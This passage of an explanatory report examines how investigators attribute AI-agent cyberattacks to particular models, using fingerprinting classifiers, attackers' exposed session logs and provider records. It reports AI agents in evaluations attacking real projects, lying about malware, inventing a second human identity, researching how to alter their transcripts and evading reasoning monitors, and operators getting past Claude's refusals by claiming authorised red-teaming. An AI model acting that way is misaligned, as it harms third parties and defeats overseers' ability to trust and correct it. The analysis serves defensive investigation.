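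*Agent trajectories as programs* also reports that similar models, and models distilled from one another, share habits. Identifying a model by its behaviour will therefore tend to confuse related models. For example, a model trained on Claude's outputs might be mistaken for Claude even if its developer never meant it to imitate Claude's behaviour.

### Models that nobody has recorded

Claude Opus 4.5 is not among the candidate models for LIDAR, AgentTrace, or the classifiers from White and colleagues and Lugoloobi and colleagues. If hackerbot-claw really ran on Opus 4.5, a closed-set version of any of these, which must choose one of its candidates, would have identified it as a different model, possibly with high confidence.

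Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier is trained to recognise 15 models, names the right one 90% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other 14. Suppose also that 20% of attackers use one of the 15, model X. Of 1,000 attackers, 200 use X, and the classifier labels 180 of them correctly. If the other 800 all use models on the list, it mislabels about 6 of them as X. A label of X is then right in 180 of 186 cases, or about 97%.

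Now suppose that 300 of the 1,000 attackers use models that are not on the list. The classifier still has to assign each of them a listed model. If a fifth of them resemble X more than any other candidate, 60 are labelled X, along with about 4 of the 500 attackers who use other listed models. A match for X is now right in only 180 of 244 cases, or about 74%. The classifier is just as accurate on the listed models as before, but in the odds formula, a match for X is now only about 11 times as likely when the attacker used X as when it did not, down from 126 times.

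A detector for unknown models can recover much of this loss. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* tested LIDAR's detector with a list of 16 models and runs from four unlisted relatives of those models. LIDAR wrongly accepted the unlisted models as listed ones in 12% to 15% of cases, compared with 90% to 100% for LLMmap, though LLMmap's detector was trained without the extra models used to develop LIDAR's. LIDAR also became more cautious about the listed models, which it both named correctly and accepted in only 71% to 76% of cases.

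In the example, suppose such a detector accepts 15% of the runs from unlisted models and correctly names X in 75% of the runs that use it. It then correctly labels 150 of the 200 attackers who use X. Of the 300 with unlisted models, it accepts 45 and labels 9 of those as X. Counting the same 4 errors as before, 150 of the 163 matches to X are correct, or about 92%. The other 50 attackers who use X receive a wrong name or none. A stricter setting in LIDAR's tests cut wrong acceptances to 2.5%, but it also cut correct identifications to about 59%.

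A model that is easy to recognise when it is listed can be hard to detect when it is unlisted. Lugoloobi and colleagues removed each of their 14 models from the classifier's examples in turn and measured how well the classifier could separate it from the rest. Most models had an AUC above 0.60, and GPT-5.4 reached 0.84 on one set of tasks. But Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to recognise when listed, scored between 0.38 and 0.47 on three of the four sets, which is worse than guessing. The classifier tended to mistake it for one of the listed models.

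### Agents in disguise

Telling a model to give a false name does not necessarily change the rest of its behaviour. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, the researchers told six models to hide or change their names. LIDAR's accuracy in identifying them stayed at 100% in OpenCode and fell from 97.2% to 91.7% in mini-swe-agent. Identification from written text had held up similarly in Shibboleth's test of lying agents, but the false names in that test belonged to models that were not candidates.

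In a harder test, Zhao and colleagues told the other five models to claim to be GPT-4o, the sixth candidate. A conventional writing-style classifier then identified the right model only 29.6% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing among the six. It recognised the real GPT-4o in 94% of trials, but its F1 for GPT-4o was only 48%, so roughly two thirds of the text it labelled GPT-4o came from other models. Zhao and colleagues think the models shifted their style towards GPT-4o's. The classifier may also have picked up the false name itself, if the models mentioned it in their text. Either way, an operator who names a well-known model could push a weak style test towards a false match.

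AgentTrace's accuracy stayed at 96.0% when models were told to pose as GPT-4o, because the instruction does not change how a model divides text into tokens. CAPTA's results might be easier to influence, since an operator could tell an agent which answers to prefer.

Changing an agent's behaviour reduces a classifier's accuracy more than changing its name. When Lugoloobi and colleagues added random delays between actions, a classifier trained on visits without delays became much less accurate. When they gave every model the same fixed browsing procedure, the average F1 fell from 92% to 44%. In both tests, training on new examples with the same change restored most or all of the lost accuracy, to 96% in the second test. An investigator can produce such examples only after working out what the operator changed.

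An operator with enough resources could train one model to behave like another. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* cites an earlier system, GhostPrint, that tuned a weaker model to imitate a fingerprint. Most thieves wouldn't make that much effort, though the Olympic Destroyer attackers made a comparable effort to imitate other groups' code.

### What could hackerbot-claw's text show?

Hackerbot-claw left 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments, as well as its profile and README. None of the three published investigations compares this text with the writing of Claude or any other model.

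Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, studied the most similar material, 33,580 pull requests by five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. The study used 41 features of the commit messages, pull request structure and code. But the agents are products, not models, and they don't include OpenClaw, the harness that BoostSecurity named. The study also had an average of more than 6,700 pull requests per agent, compared with 16 from hackerbot-claw, and none of the five agents was set up to break into the projects it contributed to.

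An analyst would therefore have to make new reference samples. The most important would come from Opus 4.5, running in OpenClaw and attacking private copies of the same projects. The analyst would also need samples made the same way with Opus 4.5's siblings and other models that attackers use. Anthropic would have to still offer Opus 4.5, and would probably have to relax its restrictions, as it did when Pasquini and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5. The reference set would also need pull requests written by people, because otherwise the classifier would attribute a human's text to whichever model it most resembled.

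Even with perfect samples of each model's writing, an analyst would have little text from the bot to compare them with. Lugoloobi and colleagues' classifier had an average F1 of 27% after 10 events, 56% after 50 and 72% after 100. Hackerbot-claw left 26 items on GitHub, but they provide less evidence than 26 independent samples would, since four of the pull requests were attempts on awesome-go within half an hour and probably repeated much of their wording. The bot also imitated other kinds of writing in some of its text. At ambient-code, for example, it presented its planted instructions as a project policy, so the analyst would need samples of models writing fake policies.

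If a classifier using wording alone identified the right model half the time, roughly as in Shibboleth's main experiment, its results in the example with unlisted models would be much worse. It would correctly label 100 of the 200 attackers who use X, but it would also wrongly label as X about 18 who use other listed models and 60 who use unlisted ones. A match to X would then be right about 56% of the time.

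A person's contribution would lower that further. The human operator in Cohen's reconstruction may have typed some of the messages or edited a model's drafts. If the analyst pools all the text, the person's phrases would shift the average away from the model's usual style, perhaps towards another model's. Leaving out the passages a person wrote or edited would help only if the analyst could identify them. The two issues in datadog-agent are the most likely to be a model's own work, but they are a very small sample.

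Even a convincing match with Opus 4.5 would not verify the rest of the profile sentence. A person could have asked Claude for the wording in an ordinary chat, pasted it into GitHub and carried out the attack by hand, with no agent involved.

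## What do an attacker's own logs show?

Nobody has published any files from hackerbot-claw's operator, so investigators had to work from GitHub and the targets' records. In other cases from 2026, investigators had the attacker's own records. Two criminals lost control of their files, and two organisations that test AI models found attacks by their own agents in records they already held.

### What an agent leaves behind

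A harness saves its sessions so that the user can return to them. It usually records each event as a line in a text file called the session transcript. Binalyze's *AI Agent Events*, a guide to software that collects evidence from computers, says these files show what an agent was asked to do, which tools it used and whether a user approved each action. Binalyze's *AI Sessions* adds that they show when the agent ran, on which project and with how many prompts. Other files on the same machine hold the harness's settings and login.

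| File | What it usually holds | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Session transcript | Prompts, replies, commands, results and times, often with the model's name | The model, the person's part in the attack, and its purpose |
| Settings | The model to request, the address that receives the requests, and which actions need approval | Which model the operator ordered, and from whom |
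| Login file | Access tokens and account identifiers | Which account the harness used |
| Command history | Commands entered outside the agent | What a person did without the agent |

A transcript helps to check the model, autonomy and purpose together, because the harness records the evidence for all three in one file, in chronological order. If investigators obtained the machine behind hackerbot-claw, they could search its transcripts for the text of the malicious issue that Datadog received at about 07:42 UTC. If they found a command that posted it at that time, the model's name would probably appear beside the reply containing the command. Earlier prompts in that session would show whether a person had asked for that issue, for an attack on Datadog, or only for a search of popular projects.

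Whoever controls the attacker's machine can edit or delete its logs. The target's records can confirm that the commands in a transcript arrived at the times shown, and the operating system on the attacker's machine may have kept its own list of the programs that ran. Neither record normally contains the model's name, so a transcript could match the target's records in every detail and still name the wrong model. Only the model provider's records could expose that. The name may also be wrong without any forgery, since a reseller can return one model's answer under another model's name.

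Forensic software can protect a transcript only from the moment of collection. Binalyze's software links a transcript's events with hashes, which would reveal later changes to an event but not changes the operator made before collection. An agent could also tamper with its own transcript. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that agents in an OpenAI test, some of which later attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, had researched how to alter or delete their transcripts.

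### The attacker who published a home directory by mistake

In the campaign that Unit 42 investigated, the agent exposed the evidence when it responded to a Telegram command from the operator by starting a file server in the operator's home directory. Unit 42's researchers could then read access keys, target lists, command history, the agent's session logs and the settings of four AI tools. Their report, which IT Brew dates to 30 July 2026, treats the exposure as an accident because the operator had taken care elsewhere to empty directories after use. A staged leak is also unlikely because it would have given away working keys.

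The files support some model names much better than others. The Hermes Agent harness sent its requests directly to DeepSeek, and a session log records an attack, so the operator almost certainly used a DeepSeek model. The Claude Code settings named an Opus model, but the requests went through a third-party proxy, which could have supplied a different model. The Claude Code history contained only ten entries, mostly connection tests and checks of which model was in use. The Codex settings named GPT-5.4, also through the proxy. Unit 42 found no Codex conversations, but the operator had limited what Codex stored, so it may still have been used.

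Unit 42 also had better evidence of autonomy than the time intervals available to hackerbot-claw's investigators. In a session on 7 May 2026, the agent looked for a vulnerable product, found that the few installations it could reach were not exploitable, and wrote that it should look for a weakness affecting more systems. It then compared ten product families, chose another target and tested about 40 addresses. The researchers found no operator input after the first task. The log would normally have recorded any, so this is good evidence that the agent chose these steps itself. The recovered log ends while the agent was still scanning, so the operator could have intervened later.

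None of the autonomous attacks succeeded. The operator used conventional tools to steal data from three organisations and to run commands on 11 servers that hosted programmers' notebooks. The report's opening calls the whole operation an "AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign", but the files show that a person carried out every attack that had confirmed results. Without those files, a victim could easily have blamed the agent for those attacks.

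The files also contained evidence of the operator's purpose. The operator, who used the names knaithe and KnYuan, is a self-described security researcher. That description was partly accurate, because the same person maintained a public tool that collected reports of new software weaknesses. But the operator also attacked a Malaysian government body for several days and searched stolen data for cookies that would give access to other people's sessions. Unit 42 places the operator in Zhuhai, China, partly based on GitHub activity, and gives no legal name. OpenAI told Unit 42 that it had already disabled an account it believes belonged to the campaign, which is consistent with the traces of Codex in the settings.

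### A thousand sessions from a stolen Claude

The other criminal stored the logs on a victim's computer. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, by a group of malware researchers, describes a break-in at a friend's server. The attacker had set up Claude Code and Codex there and used them to attack others. The friend copied the attacker's working directory before cleaning the server, and from the copy the researchers recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions and evidence of break-ins at at least 14 companies.

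According to OALABS, the attacker used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex. flyingpenguin's *Mythos Buster*, a commentary that dates the report to 16 June 2026, also names Opus 4.5. Hackerbot-claw claimed the same version, and the logs show this attacker using Claude in the same month, February 2026. Nothing links the two attackers, but the case makes hackerbot-claw's claim a little more plausible because it shows that a criminal used that model. If an analyst therefore raised the illustrative prior for that claim from 30% to 40%, a likelihood ratio of 2 would bring the estimate to about 57% instead of 46%.

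The Claude installation had belonged to a software developer, whose earliest sessions were for website design. An attacker broke into the developer's server on 2 February and copied all of it to another machine on 16 February, including the developer's old sessions. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026), a security company's study of the files that AI agents store, explains that Claude Code's login file may contain account identifiers and tokens, and that anyone with a valid token may be able to act as its owner. An investigator who read only the account details in this installation could have accused the developer. OALABS separated the two users by putting the sessions in chronological order and finding where the work changed from websites to break-ins.

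The attacker's prompts were short requests such as "recon this", with frequent spelling mistakes. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that Claude then looked up exposed services, identified possible weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them and collected the data. The attacker therefore chose the task, and Claude chose most of the steps. Cohen inferred a similar division of work for hackerbot-claw from much thinner evidence.

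OALABS identified the person behind the prompts from information he had given the agents, which a model name would not have revealed. He had used Claude to edit his résumé and had accidentally confirmed his home internet address to an agent. The address pointed to Addis Ababa, and his working hours matched business hours there. The hours alone would be weak evidence because they fit anyone who works business hours in that time zone. The résumé is stronger evidence, but only if it was his own and came from the attacker's sessions, since the same installation also held an innocent developer's work.

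He had told the agents throughout that he was working on an authorised "red team" exercise, in which an organisation hires people to attack it and test its defences. Claude raised only nine policy violations in all those sessions and Codex raised one. After a refusal, he reworded the request and stressed the authorisation. But the same files show that he then had Claude estimate how much ransom the stolen data might bring, which contradicts his claim. Claude ranked the companies by value in a report titled "Goldmine".

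CloudSEK, another security company, found a similar pretence in the transcripts of an operator who ran several agents at once. The operator reused a Chinese template that falsely described each job as an authorised test, and the working files contained over 12,000 records of compromised WordPress websites. The operator had switched off all approval requests, so no transcript from these agents would show a person approving a step. But the same person assigned the agents their work and monitored it over Telegram, so a lack of approvals doesn't rule out close supervision.

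Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports on a Cisco Talos study of prompt histories that hackers accidentally exposed online, from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Such a collection is bound to contain more careless attackers than careful ones. An operator who bothered to invent a model name might also be more likely to clear the logs.

### The testers who were also the operators

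Evaluators start the agents and keep the transcripts themselves, so they do not depend on an attacker's mistake. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives agents simulated networks to break into. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models in July 2026. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

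In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 looked online for a way to solve its challenge and mistook an unrelated GitHub project, a network scanner called myNetwork, for part of it. SC Media explains that the project's developer had an email address at a domain the agent had already seen in the test network. The agent used the account name miraholt31 to propose a code change that contained hidden malware to the project.

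Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to contribute to, noticed the malware and posted a warning. The agent denied that the change was malicious. It then opened a second account in the name of Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany, and used it to say that the change was harmless. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing an innocent person, but he ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Claude about it and stood by his warning. The maintainer rejected the change.

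Demir was right that the code was malware, but he mistook its author, an AI agent, for a person. He said he "actually thought it was a human because it was clearly lying to me", and he learned otherwise only when AISI contacted him. The agent had passed as two people even though Demir was suspicious, whereas on Moltbook a person had passed as an agent among other agents. Demir could test the code, but nothing on the page would have let him test who had written it.

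The transcript contained evidence that he could not see. Willison (2026), a programmer's blog post about the incident, reproduces a summary of the model's reasoning. In it, the agent planned to post the second account's support a few minutes after its own denial so that the support would look independent. This shows that one agent controlled both accounts and why it created the second. The same post describes how the agent, which had presented itself to people as a person, also left a fake message in another bot's name, telling other AI agents that the maintainers had approved the change.

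Agents in separate runs also found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. An outside investigator who treated each GitHub account as one attacker would have counted several agents as one. In the Brandt case, the same rule would have counted one agent as two people. AISI could tell the agents apart because it had a separate transcript for each run. It had also chosen the model for each run, so it did not need to infer the model from a name, writing style or behaviour.

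AISI held the logs, but it did not notice the activity until 28 July, three days after it began, when its security staff saw data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reading the transcripts within minutes and found the malicious change. AISI then reviewed all 122 runs, which contained more than 212,000 messages.

Even these transcripts were incomplete, because Anthropic uses a smaller model to summarize Mythos 5's reasoning and they contained only the summary. According to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, the smaller model appeared at one point to refuse to continue, writing that it would not assist with social engineering or account compromise, before the summary resumed. AISI took the refusal as a sign that the underlying reasoning was deceptive, but still could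 not say when the agent had understood that its targets were real.

One transcript also cannot show how typical the behaviour was. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), AISI's follow-up paper, tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to see whether they would attack software projects unrelated to their task.

### Anthropic searches its own records

Anthropic had started a similar search a few days before AISI's alert, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that, across six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The prompts described Claude's environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. The models were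 Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model.

The two organisations that Anthropic was able to reach had not noticed the break-ins, and Anthropic itself found them only when it searched. If someone had asked the company before the review whether its test agents were attacking real systems, it would have sincerely but wrongly said no. An operator's sincere description of an agent's purpose covers only what the operator intended and knows about.

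The first search also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic later found it in a set of transcripts that the search had left out. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. That scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity, according to Anthropic's later assessment. Because Claude did the reviewing, the result depends partly on how well one Claude model recognises misconduct by another. When Anthropic tested new automated monitors that read a model's reasoning, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they concluded from the reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

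In that incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site that most Python software is installed from. The package ran on 15 outside systems, and the model used a security company's stolen credentials to reach that company's database. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. In July, Anthropic concluded that the model had believed this. Anthropic withdrew that conclusion in a later assessment, saying it should not have relied so heavily on what the model said it believed.

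Several experiments led to the change of mind. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the original model's commands, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly said so about only about 1% of its actions during the incident. Anthropic then restarted the model from points early in the transcript and gave it stronger evidence that the internet was real. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload, this raised the share of replies that mentioned the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went on with its plan about as often as before, roughly 45% of the time. Only an unambiguous statement that the systems were live stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

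Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when told that its answer was a private note (27% of the time) than when asked in the ordinary way (13%). An agent's reasoning is therefore another self-description, separate from the record of what it did. The commands in the transcript show that Mythos 5 published the package, and the absence of human messages between them shows that it did so unprompted. Its beliefs remain uncertain, even to the company that made it and could run it again.

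Anthropic both made the model and holds the logs, so outsiders have reason to want someone else to review them. It has published the PyPI transcript and agreed to give METR access to the transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, for an independent investigation. METR could then test Anthropic's interpretation and look for incidents the company missed.

### Named models and matched logs

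Hackerbot-claw named its model, but nobody has published logs to check the claim against. In each of the four investigations above, investigators identified the models from logs, but no public account describes the agent telling its targets which model it was.

| Case | What the attacker told its targets | Model, and how investigators knew |
|---|---|---|
| hackerbot-claw | That it ran on Claude Opus 4.5 | Unconfirmed |
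| Unit 42's campaign | No model name reported | DeepSeek, from exposed logs and settings |
| OALABS's attacker | No model name reported | Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, from captured sessions |
| AISI's tests | That it was two human developers | Mythos 5, because AISI had run it |
| Anthropic's tests | No model name reported | Four Claude models, because Anthropic had run them |

The pattern has some near exceptions. Agents in AISI's tests left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents. The messages in effect admitted that an AI was acting, but AISI's account of them mentions no model. The operator in Unit 42's case openly used DeepSeek in the public tool that collected reports of weaknesses, so an outsider could have guessed the right model, but this was not a statement about the attacks. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a separate ransomware case in which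 the attacker told negotiators that frontier AI models had done much of the work. A person made this claim after the attack, and Unit 42 relays it only in general terms.

In Pasquini and colleagues' laboratory tests, the agents usually named their model and the researchers had the records to check it, so the pattern does not hold there. The visitor from the open internet called itself DeepSeek-V4.1, but as with hackerbot-claw, there is no log to check the name against.

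These logs don't suggest that bots that name their models are lying. They came from two careless criminals and two sets of tests, and the agents in the tests had no reason to advertise their makers. Only the criminals resemble hackerbot-claw's operator. If half of all such attackers announced their model, as in the earlier illustration, there would still be a one-in-four chance that neither of the two did.

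These cases don't show how often a declared model name is true, which the odds formula requires. Estimating that would take a set of attackers who declared a model and whose logs were also exposed, and no such case from a real attack is public. Talos and others who hold large sets of captured sessions could start to fill this gap by reporting, for each session, whether the agent named a model in a profile, commit or web request, and whether that name matched the transcript.

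## What can the company that runs the model confirm?

A model provider receives an attacker's session as it happens, while investigators see the session logs only when the attacker is careless. With each request, an agent's harness sends the model the conversation so far, including the operator's instructions and the results of earlier commands. If hackerbot-claw ran on Claude through Anthropic's own service, Anthropic at one time had most of the information that Cohen had to infer from timestamps.

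### Matching an attack to a session

The provider doesn't see what reaches the target, so the target has to supply the text to search for. Datadog could send Anthropic the exact wording and time of the malicious issue it received at about 07:42 UTC. The best strings to search for are long, unusual and written by the attacker. Several are better than one, since a script may have shortened or re-encoded some of the text after the model produced it.

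Anthropic would then look for those strings in what Claude wrote before that time. An agent that posts its own issues writes the text seconds before posting it. But Cohen thought the bot had prepared some of its changes in advance, so the search should go back at least a few days.

The search should cover only Claude's output, because Anthropic also received the attacker's text as input from other accounts. The reviewer at ambient-code was Claude Sonnet 4.6, so Anthropic received the planted instructions whatever model the attacker used. Anyone who later pasted one of the issues into Claude to ask what it did would also have sent Anthropic the text. If the search included input, investigators could mistake a victim's account for the attacker's.

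The most convincing match would be a session in which Claude writes the issue, uses a tool to post it and receives GitHub's reply with the new issue's number. GitHub assigns that number only on posting, so the reply ties the session to the event. The reply also makes it very unlikely that a person asked Claude for the wording in an ordinary chat and posted it by hand. The session record would show which model Anthropic's servers had used, regardless of the model name in the operator's settings, as well as which account had sent the request and what the operator had asked for in earlier messages.

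Outsiders sometimes start such a search. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists partners, public sources and the company's own tools among the ways it finds misuse. In one case, a tip from INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner, led Anthropic to an account in the Central African Republic that was producing pro-Russian radio content. The project's research also independently confirmed who was involved. However, that case involved propaganda, and the tip was not a set of strings from a break-in.

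### When the search finds nothing

A search could fail for many reasons, whether or not the bot runs on Claude as claimed.

| How the attacker got a model | What Anthropic would find | Was it Claude? |
|---|---|---|
| From Anthropic, with the text still on file | Text, model and account | Yes |
| From Anthropic, after deletion of the text | No text | Yes |
| From Anthropic's models on Amazon's cloud | No text, since any stored copy is with Amazon | Yes |
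| From a reseller that forwards requests to Anthropic | Text and model, but the reseller's account | Yes |
| From a reseller that swaps in another model | Nothing | No, though the operator may think so |
| From another company, or by running an open-weight model | Nothing | No |

The most likely obstacle to checking claims about an old attack is that the company has deleted the text. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company deletes text sent through its API, the interface that programs use, within 30 days. Hackerbot-claw's last known attack was on 2 March 2026, so under that rule Anthropic would have deleted the attack's text by 1 April. Some customers have agreements under which Anthropic stores nothing. Claude Code users on personal subscriptions can delete their sessions, which Anthropic then removes from its systems within 30 days.

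Anthropic may, however, keep the text of a session for up to two years if its automated classifiers flag the session as breaking its rules. For hackerbot-claw, that would mean until early 2028. A search made now would therefore probably succeed only if a classifier flagged the session at the time.

Requests that go through another company's cloud are even harder to confirm. On Amazon Bedrock, which sells access to Claude and other models, customers decide whether Amazon stores their text, and InfoQ (2026) says Amazon stores nothing by default. AWS's *Data retention* says nothing has changed for models released before Claude Fable 5, including Opus 4.5.

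Sessions with newer models leave more records. Since 9 June 2026 Anthropic has required text from its most capable models to be stored for 30 days on every platform, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Text from Bedrock or Google's cloud stays there, however, so Anthropic could not search all of it alone. Anthropic is also loosening the requirement. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that businesses objected because they wanted to use the models with sensitive information. Under the replacement, described in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, customers can keep the monitoring data in cloud storage that they control. OpenAI has announced a system for checking safety without storing prompts. Customers have good reasons to want these changes, but they will leave providers with fewer old sessions to search.

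The odds formula shows how much a failed search should count. In the earlier illustration, the profile's statement raised the chance that the bot ran on Opus 4.5 to about 46%. Suppose Anthropic would find a match 40% of the time if the claim were true, and never if it were false. A failed search then lowers the estimate only to about 34%. If Anthropic would find a match 95% of the time, a failed search lowers it to about 4%. A provider that reports "no match" should also say which platforms and dates it searched, so that readers can judge how likely the search was to find a match if the claim were true.

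### What Anthropic saw of GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes the best-known case that a provider has reported from its own records. Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code in mid-September 2025, spent ten days tracing the activity, and banned the accounts. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002, using its label for attackers that misuse AI, Generative Threat Group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

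The operators had built a framework around Claude Code. A person entered a target, and the framework split the work into small tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to several instances of Claude. MCP connected Claude to ordinary open-source hacking tools. The operators told Claude they worked for security companies and were testing defences.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It based that on the pace and volume of requests and on how much more data Claude read than wrote. In a shorter summary, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in.

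This is better evidence than anyone has for hackerbot-claw's autonomy, because a provider can see when a person typed something and doesn't have to guess from gaps between attacks. But Anthropic doesn't say what its percentage is a share of. If it were working time, the person's share in the example would be about 1% to 14%, whereas Anthropic put human effort at 10 to 20 percent. Anthropic also got the AI's speed wrong. Its summary at first said the AI had made thousands of requests per second, and a correction the next day changed this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". The first figure was hundreds of times too high, and readers had no logs to check it against.

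Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only the group's use of Claude, so the attackers may have used other models for other work. Claude also reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. Claude's report of a successful break-in therefore doesn't prove that one happened, and the provider and the victim need each other's records.

### The objections, and Anthropic's answers

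Critics' first complaint was that they could not check any of the report's claims. Security companies usually accompany such a report with indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses, domain names and file hashes that other organisations can look for in their own records. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, pointed out that this report had none, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Dan Tentler, a founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*.

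The Stack contrasted the report with one that the security company Volexity had published the month before. Volexity included indicators and argued that a group with suspected links to China was using LLMs, citing the group's nonsensical decisions, its tempo and the variety of its campaigns. Anthropic knew that Claude was involved and didn't have to infer it as Volexity did, but it gave outsiders nothing to connect Claude with an attack.

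Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research laboratories and others under information-sharing agreements, and had not wanted to release them to the public. This answers the complaint that the findings were useless to defenders, but it does little to help readers judge whether the findings are true, because they know of the private sharing only from Anthropic.

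The autonomy figure drew as much doubt. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, said in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* that the operation looked like a "hybrid model". Her reasons were that people supervised the critical decisions and had to correct credentials Claude had invented. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, noted that nobody outside the company knew how often people had stepped in.

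Klein conceded much of this to CyberScoop. Humans had built the framework, which was the hardest part of the system, and a person had to review the results before Claude moved from mapping a target to testing its defences. Klein thought the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten, but said "it's not fully automatic or fully agentic". Anthropic's summary had described an attack "without substantial human intervention". The two statements agree only if the work of building the framework is left out.

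Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, compared GTG-1002 with 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. GTG-1002 used 30 of the techniques in a standard catalogue of attack methods. The median account used 16, and some low-risk accounts used more than 30. They concluded that the group stood out for the software it had put around the model, which let Claude carry out many stages of an attack in sequence. This supports Klein's description of the framework, and it is also fairly close to the view of critics who thought that Claude was running familiar tools.

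Tentler's other objection now looks weak. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Tentler asked why models would give attackers what they want "90% of the time" while refusing everybody else. The 90% figure was the share of the work that Claude did, not how often it obeyed. The sessions that OALABS later recovered also show that a far less skilled attacker could get Claude to cooperate by claiming authorisation.

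The attribution to China is the hardest part to assess. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored attackers, and that its targets suited the Ministry of State Security. He also said the operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to do nothing on a Chinese holiday. As in the OALABS case, the hours alone are weak evidence, and the holiday is only slightly stronger. The attribution must rest mostly on infrastructure details that Anthropic has not published and on evidence that Klein said could not be made public.

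Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would choose an American model whose owner was likely to catch it, and suggested the group wanted to be seen. Anthropic's records can show what the operators asked Claude to do, but probably not why they chose Claude.

### The September 2026 report

Ten months later, Anthropic published much more in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It describes misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and links several groups of accounts to attackers others had already named.

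| Anthropic's label | Who it was, according to Anthropic | Grounds given | Indicators published |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | An actor that public reporting links to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group | Methods, targets, and a Russian-speaking operator's handle | Yes |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion collective | Shared approach and aims, and aliases | Network addresses, Telegram groups and places where stolen data went |
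| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking operators, probably in Changsha, two of them students | Little explanation | No |
| GTG-50029 | A French-speaking political hacker, not named | Language and targets | Network addresses, domains and services |

Anthropic's wording varies with the evidence. It says only that its view of GTG-20006 is "consistent with public reporting", and it calls the ShinyHunters operators "suspected" affiliates. The operators had their own tools and ways of working, but Anthropic concluded from their approach and aims that they were part of one operation. It is surprisingly specific about the students in Changsha, saying that one had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another. Such details could come from a résumé or a cover letter, as they did in the OALABS case, but Anthropic doesn't say where it got them.

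Anthropic also warns that skilled work is becoming a less reliable sign of a well-funded group, because a lone hacker with stolen access to Claude can now run a campaign that would once have needed a team. Names, servers and habits therefore matter more for attribution, and a provider sees them when operators discuss them with the model.

Outsiders can now check part of Anthropic's account, which partly answers Beaumont's objection from 2025. A company can search its network records for the addresses on Anthropic's lists, and a match would suggest that one of these groups had visited. There is also some independent evidence. GTG-20006 attacked hotel guests by taking over the Wi-Fi systems they connected to, a method Microsoft had described in July 2026. But the lists cover only the attackers' side of the traffic and contain no prompts or outputs, so a company that found a match would still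 have only Anthropic's word that Claude was involved.

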